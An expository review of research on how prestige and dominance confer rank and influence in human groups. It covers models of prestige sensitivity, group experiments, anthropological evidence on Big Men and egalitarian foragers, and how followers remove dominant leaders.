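A single lost fight can end an animal's dominance. Prestige usually fades more slowly, and Jiménez and Mesoudi describe two ways this happens. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men's reputations as hunters rise and then fall with age, much as their hunting success does. A person can also keep people's respect but lose influence over them. Among the Tsimané of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters are still respected, but hunting matters less than it used to. In the village researchers studied, hunting ability no longer gave a man more influence over community disputes, while formal education and fluent Spanish did.

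### How free choices concentrate influence

Lee and Yamamoto describe prestige hierarchies as egalitarian because the people at the bottom defer voluntarily. But influence is still very unequal if most people choose to follow the same person. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model, an experiment and a simulation of evolution to study how unequal it becomes.

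The model has 400 people, who start with different beliefs. At each step a person either thinks up a new belief, which is fairly rare, or copies someone. Every time somebody copies a person, that person's prestige rises by one, and old prestige gradually decays. The chance of choosing a particular person is proportional to a weight:

weight = (1 + P)^s × e^(−dD)

Here *P* is the person's prestige, *D* is the distance between the two people, and *d* sets how much distance matters. The exponent *s* is prestige sensitivity. When *s* is 0, people ignore prestige. Doubling 1 + *P* doubles the weight when *s* is 1 and quadruples it when *s* is 2.

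A small example without distance or decay shows why the exponent matters. Marta and Jon are equally good potters, but by chance three apprentices have copied Marta and two have copied Jon. If *s* is 2, Marta's weight is 4² = 16 and Jon's is 3² = 9, so the next apprentice copies Marta with probability 16/25, or 64%. After ten apprentices choose at those odds, Marta's prestige rises to 9.4 on average and Jon's to 5.6, and the next ten then choose Marta 71% of the time. The table continues the calculation for several sensitivities, using average numbers and updating prestige after every ten choices.

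| Prestige sensitivity | Marta's share of the first ten | Of the third ten | Of the fifth ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| 2.76 | 69% | 92% | 98% |

Marta's lucky lead shrinks when the sensitivity is below 1, stays in proportion when it is 1, and keeps growing when it is above 1, even though she is no better than Jon.

Morgan and colleagues found much the same in their full model, in which nobody is more skilled than anyone else. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal prestige and 1 when one person has it all. When distance did not matter, inequality rose sharply once sensitivity passed about 1.25, and at 1.5 or more the whole population ended up deferring to a single person. When distance did matter, the effect was slightly weaker, because people gave more weight to those nearby.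 Nobody in the model tries to gain prestige, so an individual can end up with nearly all the influence without wanting status.

#### Measuring people's sensitivity

To measure real people's sensitivity, the researchers recruited 800 participants online and assigned them to 80 groups of ten. On each of 50 trials, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour had more dots. The split was always 42 to 38, and participants answered correctly about 65% of the time. In the last 40 trials, they also had to choose a group member and copy that person's answer. A table showed how often others had copied each member so far, and how accurate each member had been over the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 trials, depending on the group. Participants earned money for correct answers, including copied ones, but nothing when others copied them.

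After excluding 149 people who did not finish the debriefing, the researchers estimated a prestige sensitivity of 2.76 (95% credible interval 2.61 to 2.91) from 20,035 choices by 638 of the remaining participants. That is well above the level at which everyone in the model followed one person. The real groups were less unequal than that, but their Gini coefficients still averaged 0.47, compared with about 0.08 for random copying in a full group of ten.

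Differences in accuracy also contributed to this inequality. Participants were even more sensitive to these than to differences in prestige, with an estimated exponent of about 22, which gives someone with eight of the last ten answers right about 20 times as much accuracy-based weight as someone with seven. Participants gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy when the table showed one past answer for each member, but only 0.40 times as much when it showed ten. The average Gini coefficient was 0.51 in both cases, so influence became concentrated whether people relied mainly on others' choices or on past accuracy.

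Participants had to copy someone, but they could choose whom. The experiment therefore shows how people distribute deference, but not how much they would defer if they were free to keep their own answers.

#### Would this sensitivity evolve?

In the simulation of evolution, 2,000 individuals in groups of 20 completed 40 trials of a task. Individuals differed in ability, and those who deferred to more able group members had more offspring. The offspring inherited a blend of their parents' sensitivities to prestige and accuracy, with small random changes. After 5,000 generations, sensitivity to prestige had settled at around 3 and sensitivity to accuracy at around 20, close to the values measured in people.

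The human participants only partly matched the simulation. The simulated individuals always evolved to give prestige more weight than accuracy, while the participants did so only when they saw a single past answer. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people are warier of prestige because irrelevant things can distort it in real life, which could not happen in the simulation.

The simulation gives a good reason for followers to be this sensitive to prestige, at least in this kind of task. It does not explain why anyone would want to be prestigious, because individuals gained nothing when others deferred to them. Followers also did not have to give experts anything in return for access, so neither the simulation nor the experiment tests that part of the theory. Prestige does bring benefits in real communities, though. Morgan and colleagues cite research among the Tsimané in which prestigious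 men had more children and more allies, and got their way more often in group disputes. Such benefits could have favoured a desire for prestige as well as a tendency to follow it.

### How well prestige tracks skill

A group benefits from concentrated influence only if the influential people are competent. In the dot experiment, how often this happened depended on how many of one another's past trials participants could see. When they saw ten, a person one standard deviation more accurate than the group average ended up with about 51% more prestige. When they saw one, the figure was about 8%, and the researchers could not rule out zero. In those groups, several poor judges became quite prestigious, and participants relied most heavily on prestige because a single past answer was little evidence of accuracy.

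Prestige can have even less to do with a particular task when group members already know each other. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, recruited 30 groups of five in Cornwall, England, from organisations such as sports clubs, bands, chess clubs and businesses. Members answered 40 general-knowledge questions, such as how much a camel weighs, first alone and then as a team. They then voted in secret for someone to represent them in a bonus round, and finally rated one another's prestige, dominance, likeability and influence on the team's answers.

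In these groups, members rated as influential tended to score high on prestige or on dominance, and the two ratings were statistically independent. But people with better quiz scores were not rated higher on either.

The votes, by contrast, tended to go to members who had scored well, even though nobody knew the others' scores. A score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled a member's odds of nomination. The same difference in perceived influence multiplied the odds by about 4.5, but participants rated influence after voting, so some may have raised their rating of the person they had just chosen. Women were less likely than men to win the nomination, although their scores were no different.

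Brand and Mesoudi suggest that prestige may be specific to an activity, or may change too slowly for one quiz to affect it. For example, the best knitter in a knitting group may not be good at quiz questions about the weight of a camel. Their other results fit the information-goods theory fairly well, because people whom several members had earlier named as someone to learn from received higher ratings for prestige but not for dominance. The votes also suggest that a group can choose a competent person for a job without raising that person's general standing.

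Jiménez and Mesoudi found the wider evidence hard to interpret, largely because many studies measured prestige or skill indirectly. In one, Tsimané participants listed the important men in their village, and 72% of nominations went to men with formal positions, so the lists partly measured who held office. A study of the Hadza is more convincing because the researchers tested the hunters directly. Men with better reputations as hunters did better at archery, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, though they did not have sharper eyesight.

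Signs of prestige can also mislead people who have better information available. In another experiment, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had supposedly looked at each design. The researchers had made up these viewing times, which were unrelated to how well the arrowheads worked. When participants could also see the real scores, they still used the viewing times about as much as the scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that this may partly have been habit, because participants had seen only the viewing times in two earlier rounds.

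### When a prestigious leader becomes more cooperative

In many small societies, the person others want to learn from also leads them. The Big Man of Melanesia is the best-known example. He holds no formal office and attracts followers through his skill at gardening, public speaking, magic or war. He organises their work and gives away much of what it produces, which puts others in his debt. His main sphere of influence rarely includes more than 80 people.

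Henrich and colleagues built a model to test whether copying alone could make such followers cooperate. A group of *n* people, including a leader, can work on a joint project such as a turtle hunt. Anyone who helps gives up an amount *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which all *n* members share equally. A helper gets back *b*/*n*, which is less than *c*, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. The leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader with probability *p*, and otherwise does what he learned as a child.

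In a large group, helping spreads roughly when *p*²*b* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that a follower copies the leader, *b* is the benefit of helping and *c* is its cost. The probability is squared because helping is favored only if helpers tend to be grouped with other helpers, and the leader causes this when two followers both copy the same example. If followers copy half the time, *b* has to be more than four times *c*. If they copy 70% of the time, about twice *c* is enough. Helping spreads more easily in small groups, where the leader's own contribution also makes a noticeable difference.

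Helping can spread in large groups only if followers also keep the habit and pass it on, rather than going along with the leader briefly, out of respect or fear, and then returning to their old ways. Henrich and colleagues think this may be why high-ranking primates generate so little cooperation. Others may give way to them but seldom learn lasting habits from them.

#### Why the effect on leaders is limited to small groups

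The model also predicts when natural selection would make prestigious leaders more cooperative than they would otherwise be. Suppose helping takes 1 unit from the helper and produces 3 units that the group shares equally, and followers copy the leader half the time. In a group of five, a leader who helps gets back 0.6 from her own work and 1.2 from the followers who copy her, a net gain of 0.8. She would still gain by helping in a group of 100.

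But a gene that makes leaders helpful may also affect people who never lead. Suppose it also causes one in five of the followers who carry it to help. Nobody copies them, so each loses by helping, and there are many more followers than leaders.

| | Group of 5 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's net gain from helping | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Each affected follower's net loss | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Followers for each leader | 4 | 99 |
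| Followers' total loss if the gene affects one in five | 0.32 | 19.2 |

In the small group, the leader's gain outweighs the followers' losses, so the gene can spread. In the large group, the losses far outweigh the gain. Henrich and colleagues therefore predict that prestigious people have an evolved extra inclination to cooperate, but only in small groups. Their model leaves out reputation, punishment and competition between leaders, any of which might keep the leader of a large group generous.

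One experiment fits the idea that prestigious people are more generous when others may follow their example. After a trivia contest, researchers gave some players gold stars and applause, supposedly for doing well but in fact at random. Pairs then played a game in which one player chose first whether to cooperate. Players with stars cooperated 55% of the time when they went first and 13% when they went second. Players without stars cooperated 33% of the time when they went first. Second players copied first players with stars 45% of the time and those without stars 30% of the time.

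A leader can also use his followers against outsiders. Henrich and colleagues describe how a Big Man's closest followers may admire his skill, while people at the edge of his influence obey because those followers could hurt them.

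## Whether coercion also wins rank among people

People at the edge of a Big Man's influence obey him out of fear, and psychologists disagree about how much human rank depends on such fear. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) compares three falsifiable positions.

| Position | What raises someone's rank | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
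| Competence | Others think the person is useful to them | People give way to someone they fear but consider useless |
| Conflict | Others think the person can and will hurt them | People give way to someone useful whom nobody fears |
| Two routes | Either fear or respect is enough | Fear makes no difference among people who are equally respected, or respect makes none among people who are equally feared |

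People in a Fijian village can take advice from the best yam grower without fearing him, which is evidence against the conflict position. The remaining dispute is whether being feared raises a person's rank beyond what respect alone would. This is hard to settle because the same trait can produce both fear and respect. A strong man can beat his neighbours or defend them, and either could explain his high rank.

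### A test among strangers

Cheng and colleagues tested all three positions in the group discussions that they later showed to people wearing eye trackers. They put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member could earn $5 if the group's ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another's dominance on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" and prestige on statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

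The researchers measured influence in three ways: ratings by group members, ratings by two observers who watched the videos, and the distance between each student's private ranking and the group's final one. If a student had ranked the oxygen tanks first and the group ranked them third, that added two to the distance. A small total distance counted as high influence. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

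| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence, from the rankings | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so respect cannot explain why the dominant students had influence. More dominant students had higher influence ratings in 35 of the 36 groups, whereas the competence position predicts that dominance has no effect on influence, or a negative one, once prestige is held constant.

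Dominance had a much smaller effect on what the groups decided than on what people thought had happened. With a correlation of 0.17, the more dominant of two randomly chosen students would have had more influence on the ranking only about 55% of the time. The measure is also rough, because a student who agreed with everyone else from the start would score as influential without persuading anyone.

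It is also doubtful that the students feared each other much. The average dominance rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and one student could do little to another in 20 minutes. Cheng and colleagues object that in earlier experiments where coercion failed, the people playing the dominant part posed no real threat and some appeared only on video. That objection is fair, but it applies to some extent to their own groups. When they used the observers' ratings of who was "bossy and pushy" instead of the members' ratings, the link between dominance and the group's ranking fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

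### Whether the advantage lasts

It may be easier to coerce strangers for 20 minutes than to coerce people for months when they can talk to each other about it. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 project groups through a 16-week course. The students spent four hours a week with their groups, and the project counted for 30% of their grade. In weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16, they rated their teammates' dominance, prestige and social rank. They rated rank by who led the group, who got attention and who was assertive.

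In week 2, prestige and dominance both seemed to help people gain rank. Prestige had a correlation of 0.32 with rank after controlling for dominance, and dominance had a correlation of 0.20 after controlling for prestige. After that, the two diverged. The researchers estimated how a change in one rating affected later ratings of the others. The effect of prestige on later rank was 0.33, with a 95% credible interval from 0.05 to 0.66. The effect of dominance was 0.12, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.38, which includes zero.

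Redhead and colleagues call the long-term result for dominance inconclusive. The estimate for dominance is still positive, and its interval and the one for prestige overlap for most of their length, so the result is a little weaker than the summary people often give, that dominance fades while prestige lasts. The students' average ratings over the whole course are better evidence of fading. They correlated with rank at 0.78 for prestige and −0.02 for dominance, though the interval around the second figure is wide.

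Rank also raised later prestige, and did so more than prestige raised rank. Once someone led a group, the others came to think more highly of that person's abilities. A correlation between prestige and rank in an established group may therefore partly reflect respect for whoever is already in charge.

In other long-term studies, dominant people did have influence. Zeng and colleagues describe research on more than 350 business students who worked intensively in teams of five or six for a month. Those whom teammates considered dominant at the start had more influence at the end, even after controlling for their initial influence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that dominance works better where norms of equality are weaker, as they may be in business schools. Dominant people were also influential in Brand and Mesoudi's Cornish teams, whose members had known each other even longer.

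Zeng and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of careers by Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, in which aggressive behaviour at work was associated with greater power. This is weaker evidence that coercion wins rank than it first appears, because disagreeable people gained no more power overall than anyone else. The researchers measured people's personalities before they started work and their power about 14 years later. Disagreeable people were more aggressive, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous to colleagues, which hurt them about as much. Aggression may well help someone who is otherwise pleasant to work with, but the people most inclined to be aggressive usually aren't.

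### Fear or apparent competence

Dominant people might also gain influence because others mistake their confidence for ability. Anderson and Kilduff tested this in 2009 with two experiments, on 68 and 100 people. They measured how dominant (assertive and forceful) each person's personality was, then gave small groups a task. In the second experiment, the task was a set of maths problems. The participants had told the researchers, but not their teammates, their scores on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

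Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest* reports that people who spoke up most got the highest ratings for leadership and mathematical ability, even when their test scores did not justify it. On average, the leaders scored the same as everyone else. In Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, Anderson says dominant people took charge mainly because "they jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

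Fear plays no part in this account. The group gives influence to the people it thinks are best at the task, as the competence position predicts, but it misjudges who they are. The position is therefore better stated as a claim about apparent competence, because the member who seems most able may not be the most able.

Anderson and Kilduff's explanation would also account for some, but not all, of the results from the moon exercise, where the dominant students probably talked a great deal. If those students had gained influence only by seeming competent, the others should have respected them more, and dominance and prestige would have gone together, but they did not. However, Anderson and Kilduff measured forceful personality, while Cheng and colleagues asked teammates whom they feared, so the researchers may have been studying somewhat different kinds of people.

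Body language can create the same false impression as talking first. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026) reviews experiments on reactions to people who stand upright with an expanded chest, a slight smile and the head tilted back. Observers automatically associate this posture with high status, even when the person's clothes suggest the opposite. People on a remote Fijian island, where custom forbids such displays, make the same association. Faking the posture is risky, because people who think the pride is undeserved tend to see the person as arrogant. But a group that has no other way to check someone's ability will discover that the pride is undeserved late, if at all.

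### What ratings of esteem can miss

Durkee and colleagues used an existing survey instead of observing groups. In it, 2,751 people in 14 countries, most of them students, had rated how 240 behaviours, traits and events would affect a person's "status and reputation" in the eyes of peers. The items included "being physically strong", "doing work for charity" and "being mean or nasty to others". Separately, four groups totalling 425 Americans judged what each item implied about a person. One group rated the person's ability to benefit others, the second their willingness to make sacrifices for others, the third their ability to harm and punish people, and the fourth their willingness to use aggression and intimidation for selfish ends.

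Each of the four judgments was associated with higher status when considered alone. When the researchers held the other three constant, ability and willingness to benefit others had effects of 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations. The ability to harm had an effect of 0.11 on men's status and 0.06 on women's, and only the figure for men was clearly above zero. Willingness to intimidate had no clear effect on men's or women's status. Durkee and colleagues conclude that harming people does not reliably raise someone's status unless it also benefits the group, and that this favours the competence position over the two-route one.

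The reply from Zeng and colleagues comes partly from people whose theory was being criticized, since co-authors Cheng and Henrich had both worked on the moon experiment. One of their objections is statistical. Items that suggested an ability to harm usually also suggested an ability to help, and the correlations in the data averaged 0.82. When two factors are this closely correlated, estimates of their separate effects depend on the few items where they differ, and small changes in the data can shift the effect from one to the other. Zeng and colleagues report that a reanalysis designed to address this found an important role for dominance, though a smaller one than for prestige.

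The other objection is that the survey asked about "status and reputation", and some translations used the local word for "prestige". A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gangster would still say that threatening shopkeepers doesn't improve a man's reputation. Dominance works against people's wishes, so a survey of what they approve of will tend to miss it. Durkee and colleagues have good evidence that fear contributes little to rank in the sense of esteem, but their survey hardly tests whether it contributes to rank in the sense of getting one's way.

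A better test would measure respect and obedience separately. Researchers came closest to this in a study of the Tsimané, which found that bigger and stronger men were more likely to win fights and get their way in disputes, but were not more respected. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to hurt people brings influence directly. Durkee and colleagues could answer that a group values strong men because they settle quarrels and deter enemies, but then we would expect people to respect these men at least somewhat more. But the stronger men also had more supporters, and some may have won their disputes because of them.

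The evidence from children is clearer. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of German children aged 8 to 11 played with a single attractive toy. Some children got more time with it by helping and giving advice. Others did just as well by pushing, grabbing and insulting. Related research found that the most successful children used both methods. But the rough methods may stop working as children get older. Cheng and colleagues cite two studies in which threats and taking things were among the strongest predictors of influence between the ages of 9 and 13, but had no relationship with it between 14 and 17.

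The fear of being dismissed by a manager is familiar to most working adults but almost absent from all these experiments. Students in a project group, for example, can't dismiss each other. Zeng and colleagues point out that institutions give their leaders control over rewards and punishments, and that someone may win such a post through skill. When a widely admired surgeon becomes head of a department, the junior doctors have reason to agree with her out of fear as well as respect. Studying groups of equals makes it easier to separate the two, but probably understates how much fear matters where some people hold power over others' jobs.

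### When followers prefer a dominant leader

People sometimes choose forceful leaders rather than merely submitting to them. *Rebels with a cause* (Van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research showing that people are usually reluctant to give influence to dominant individuals, but become more willing when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. Redhead and colleagues cite a similar finding about war.

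Experiments by Van Kleef and colleagues help explain which dominant people others accept. People who break rules seem more dominant but usually less worthy of respect. Participants in one study gave stronger support as a leader to a student who broke the university's dress rules but followed those of their fraternity or sorority than to one who did the reverse. In another, people gave more leadership tasks to an employee who broke the company's rules when that was the only way to follow the team's rules. Participants seem to have tolerated defiance that showed loyalty to the group, and respected the person more for it.

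*Dominance meets competence* (2026), a review in *The British Journal of Social Psychology*, argues from the importance of context that there is a single route to leadership. It argues that dominance need not be violent or antisocial, and that followers value it as a kind of competence when it would benefit them. They should want a dominant leader when the group needs someone to settle internal conflicts, secure and defend resources, or deal with outside threats. A village at war may prefer an aggressive headman for the same reason that it prefers a skilled boat-builder when it needs boats.

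This explains well why preferences change with circumstances, which a fixed tendency to submit to frightening people would not. It explains much less about leaders whom nobody selected. The shopkeeper pays because the gangster is good at hurting people, but it would be strange to call that a competence that benefits the shopkeeper. If the theory counted it as one because paying is better than having his windows broken, no example of coercion could count against the theory.

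Who judges the leader also matters. Durkee and colleagues suggest that harming others is most effective for gaining rank when a coalition does it to outsiders, because the coalition's members benefit. Those members may be right that their leader is useful, and his victims may be right that he is only dangerous, so a researcher who interviewed only his allies would find support for the competence position.

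On balance, the two-route position describes human groups better than the other two, as long as it doesn't treat the routes as equal. Skill and usefulness raise rank in almost every setting that researchers have studied. Dominance has a weaker effect that depends on the setting, and some of that effect arises because dominant people seem competent or are useful against somebody else. Fear alone probably adds little to rank among students, who can mostly ignore one another, and more wherever people can't easily leave.

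### Whether the smartest people lead

Zador and LeCun's remark that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us" concerns intelligence, which is only one kind of competence. The best evidence on it is a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), *Intelligence and Leadership*, which combined results from 151 samples of people and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. Leadership here included both who became a leader and how well leaders did. The correlation was 0.21 before correcting for samples whose members were unusually alike in intelligence.

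Intelligence is only loosely related to leadership. With a correlation of 0.27, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would rank higher on leadership about 59% of the time. Leadership was more strongly related to how intelligent other people thought someone was than to how they scored on intelligence tests, as we would expect if groups often mistake confidence for ability.

If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of this size means that the top 1% of people for leadership would have an average IQ of about 111, only moderately above the population's 100. About one in 20 of them would also be in the top 1% for intelligence. Such people are rare, as Zador and LeCun say, but the remark is misleading in that they would be five times as common as chance would produce.

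However, the remark was about people who seek power, while Judge and colleagues measured who led and how well. *Dominance and prestige*, a review of research on the two strategies, notes that people in some studies used both, since a wish for high rank can motivate either. A correlation between intelligence and leadership cannot show whether intelligent people are more or less likely than others to want high rank.

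#### Much larger differences in ability

LeCun himself has said that people are fairly uniform in intelligence. This limits what we can conclude from the correlation of 0.27, because the size of a correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Suppose each extra standard deviation of ability always adds 0.27 standard deviations of influence, and everything else that affects influence, such as charm, ambition and luck, varies as much as it does now. The table shows the correlation researchers would find in groups whose ability varied less or more than it does among people.

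| Spread of ability in the group | Correlation between ability and influence |
|---|---|
| Half the human spread | 0.14 |
| The human spread | 0.27 |
| Twice the human spread | 0.49 |
| Ten times the human spread | 0.94 |

Ability has the same effect in every row, but luck and charm hide most of that effect in the first row, while ability determines almost the whole outcome in the last. A weak correlation among people is therefore poor evidence that a much larger advantage in ability would bring little influence.

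It isn't good evidence for the opposite view either, since nobody knows whether the effect stays the same outside the measured range. It might level off or even reverse, as it did in Antonakis's study of leaders, perhaps because followers no longer understood the cleverest ones. It might also grow, if someone far more able could do things no person can, such as predicting how a whole group will react to a proposal. Measurements of people fit both possibilities about equally well.

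The same limit applies to coercion. Even a weak adult can hurt a strong one with a weapon or a few friends, so nobody in these studies was too strong for others to resist. The studies show how much people gain by frightening others who could fight back or leave, but we can't infer from them how much someone would gain if their victims could do neither.

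## What keeps skilled people from ruling by force

In most experiments on human rank, followers were free to fight back or walk away, but anthropologists can compare societies in which followers had more or less of this freedom. Such differences affect skilled people as well as bullies, because others depend on their skills. A healer's skill brings her prestige if she treats everyone who comes, but dominance if she refuses to treat anyone who crosses her.

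### How skill came to matter more than fighting

The primatologist Bernard Chapais argued in 2015 that dependence of this kind gives competent individuals power among both monkeys and people. In his account, other monkeys fear a high-ranking monkey but also seek its company, because it is good at something that helps them. A monkey that wins its quarrels, for example, makes a useful ally. Chapais sees this attraction as an early form of prestige, and thinks that people's admiration for experts descends from it.

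The change came with cumulative culture, which is knowledge that each generation adds to. Once people made boats, medicines and songs, a person could excel at making any of them. The old attraction to high-ranking animals then extended to whoever excelled at each activity, and fighting became one valuable skill among many.

Weapons may have helped keep skilled people from ruling by force. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) propose in *Zoon politikon* that lethal weapons, together with fire, cooking and a diet of large animals, gave an advantage to people who could persuade others. Once weaker people could kill him, a strong man who wanted to lead had more reason to win them over.

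Chapais concludes that competence is the only way to the top, because dominance itself takes competence. This has the same problem as calling a gangster's violence a skill that benefits the shopkeeper. But his point about dependence still holds, and it explains why skill can lead to either admiration or control.

Specialisation also makes it harder for one person to control everything. *The evolutionary anthropology of political leadership* (Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen, 2019) describes a comparison of species which found that human leaders tend to lead in one activity, while animal leaders typically lead in several. Among the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin, some older men guide the camp's movements, others lead elephant hunts, and healers have their own influence. An elephant hunter who bullied the healer might lose the healer's help when his child fell ill. Fighting ability still matters,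 however, and leaders in societies ranging from egalitarian foragers to complex chiefdoms tend to be physically formidable.

### Leaving, or finding another expert

A leader can exploit followers only until they would do better without him. Suppose a family gets 10 baskets of food a month by camping with a skilled hunter, who then starts to demand a share. The most he can take before the family leaves is

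10 − (what the family would get elsewhere − the cost of moving)

| The family's best alternative | Baskets it would get there | Cost of moving | Most the hunter can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good hunter in the same camp | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A camp two days' walk away | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Poor land that nobody else wants | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The hunter is equally skilled in every row, but the family needs him in particular more in some rows than in others. The vervet monkeys were responding to the same difference when they groomed a food provider less once she had a competitor.

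Among the Nambiquara of Brazil, several leaders compete, and they have to keep proving themselves at things like making arrow poison, singing and knowing the territory. They cannot coerce anyone. The Tagemiut of the Alaskan coast need a skilled boat owner to organise a hunt at sea, but boat owners constantly compete with one another to show skill, generosity and good judgment. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) list moving away as one of the ways foragers stay relatively equal. They explain this equality largely by self-interest, since people can want to keep their own autonomy and access to food without especially valuing equality.

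Leaders can do much more harm to followers who have nowhere else to go. Garfield and colleagues describe stratified chiefdoms in which commoners depended on economic and social systems that the chief controlled, and many died when he demanded it.

A leader can also be hard to replace because of what people believe about him. The chiefs of Tikopia, a Polynesian island, were expected to be expert farmers and canoe builders, skills other people could also learn. But commoners feared the chiefs' black magic too. Followers can compare canoe builders by looking at their canoes, but someone who believes in a curse has no safe way to test whether the chief can cast it.

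### Acting together against a bully

People who can't leave may still be able to remove a leader. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that people in small societies do this so regularly that they reverse the usual hierarchy. He called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", and P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes him as saying that in it "the rank and file itself manages to dominate".

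Boehm thought that people had kept the wish to dominate. Teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville give his maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." On this view, apes and nomadic foragers have similar inclinations, but the foragers' fear of being dominated makes them act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. This would explain why despotism is common among apes and settled farmers but rare among the nomadic foragers who came between them.

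Christopher Boehm's main evidence was a 1993 survey of 48 small-scale societies. According to Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, he found evidence in 80% of them that people had acted together to remove an overly dominant leader. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists the methods in the anthropological record: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and, at the extreme, assassination. Ridicule carries little risk for the people who use it and may be enough to restrain a man who has only begun to boast. Killing a man is dangerous, and his relatives may want revenge.

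The 80% figure does not measure how often bullies lose. A society could count toward it after a single successful revolt, even if its other bullies were obeyed until they died in old age. Garfield and colleagues also mention egalitarian peoples among whom levelling failed. Some shamans of the Ona, in Tierra del Fuego, held no office but controlled large groups through threats of ritual attack and occasional outbursts of violence. Margaret Mead wrote of the Arapesh of New Guinea that "against the really violent man the community had no redress".

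Garfield and colleagues' main objection is that Boehm, by treating equality as something followers maintain on purpose, plays down the conditions that make it possible. Egalitarian societies tend to appear where the environment is unstable and nobody can accumulate much. Garfield and colleagues add that his theory concentrates on how much bad leadership followers will tolerate, and so neglects what leaders and followers gain from each other.

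A coalition can also replace one ruler with another, as the chimpanzees Yeroen and Nikkie did when they displaced Luit. Collective punishment leads to equality only if the punishers don't then take over, and Boehm's theory needs a further reason why they wouldn't. Even where they don't take over, the equality is partial. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* reports that Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden found some kind of inequality even in the most egalitarian forager groups. Among the Nambiquara, for instance, almost no one except leaders has several wives.

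#### The risk of rebelling alone

Levelling is difficult because whoever moves first may end up alone. Suppose two followers would each gain 2 units by removing a bully, but a follower who rebels alone loses 6. If *q* is the chance that the other follower joins in, rebelling is worthwhile when 2*q* > 6(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 75%. If a lone rebel loses only 2, a chance above 50% is enough. A bully can therefore protect himself by punishing lone rebels harshly or by making followers less sure of each other. Followers can become surer of each other by complaining about him in private, which commits them to very little.

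Ronay and colleagues designed an experiment to study this problem. They put 494 online workers into pairs and told them that a leader called Anton, who did not exist, would decide how to divide a shared pot of money in some rounds of an upcoming game. They told 129 pairs that Anton valued control and used reward and punishment to get his way, and the other 118 that he was skilled, took advice and had his subordinates' respect.

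The two followers could talk online for five minutes. Each then chose to accept Anton, reject him, send him a message or leave for another group. If both rejected him, he was removed. If only one did, he stayed, and he would know which one when he divided the money.

| | Dominant leader (129 pairs) | Prestigious leader (118 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both followers rejected him | 27 | 0 |
| Only one rejected him | 16 | 1 |
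| Neither rejected him | 86 | 117 |

Talking seems to have helped followers considerably in acting together against dominant leaders. In the pairs with a dominant leader, 70 of the 258 followers (27%) voted against him. Both members rejected him in 27 pairs, whereas we would expect only nine or ten if followers had decided independently. In 22 of those 27 pairs, the followers had explicitly agreed in the chat to reject him. But five other followers voted against the leader alone because their partners broke such an agreement.

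Followers trusted the dominant leader less and gossiped about him more negatively, and both predicted whether they removed him. Their distrust came from doubts about his integrity and goodwill. Doubts about his ability made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for these.

The descriptions of the two leaders differed in more than dominance. The prestigious Anton also sounded nicer to work for, so the result does not show that skill alone would have protected him. Ronay and colleagues call the votes "moral opposition", but followers who expected their leader to keep the money also had a selfish reason to vote that way. Even though removing a dominant leader took only two people and a short conversation, 79% of them kept their position.

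Two other studies by the same team offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In one, 352 Dutch students in 58 groups acted out a dispute at an advertising firm whose head wanted a merger. Groups cast about a third of a vote more against the merger for each extra point that the student playing the head had scored on a seven-point scale of wanting authority. That student's wish to be admired had no clear effect. However, the scale measured what the students wanted, not how they behaved in the role.

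In the other study, 400 online workers read a note from a leader who either threatened to throw people off the project or offered to help them. On a seven-point scale, their wish to replace him averaged 4.25 for the threatening leader and 2.00 for the helpful one. Some of that difference may come from a made-up message that the researchers sent each worker before the workers gave their ratings. The message, supposedly from another worker, complained about the threats in one case and repeated the promise of teamwork in the other.

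### Leaders who protect their position

In 2010 the psychologists Jon Maner and Nicole Mead published five experiments on how leaders behave when they might lose their position. They measured how much participants wanted dominance over others and gave them power over a group task. They told some leaders that their position was secure and others that they could lose it.

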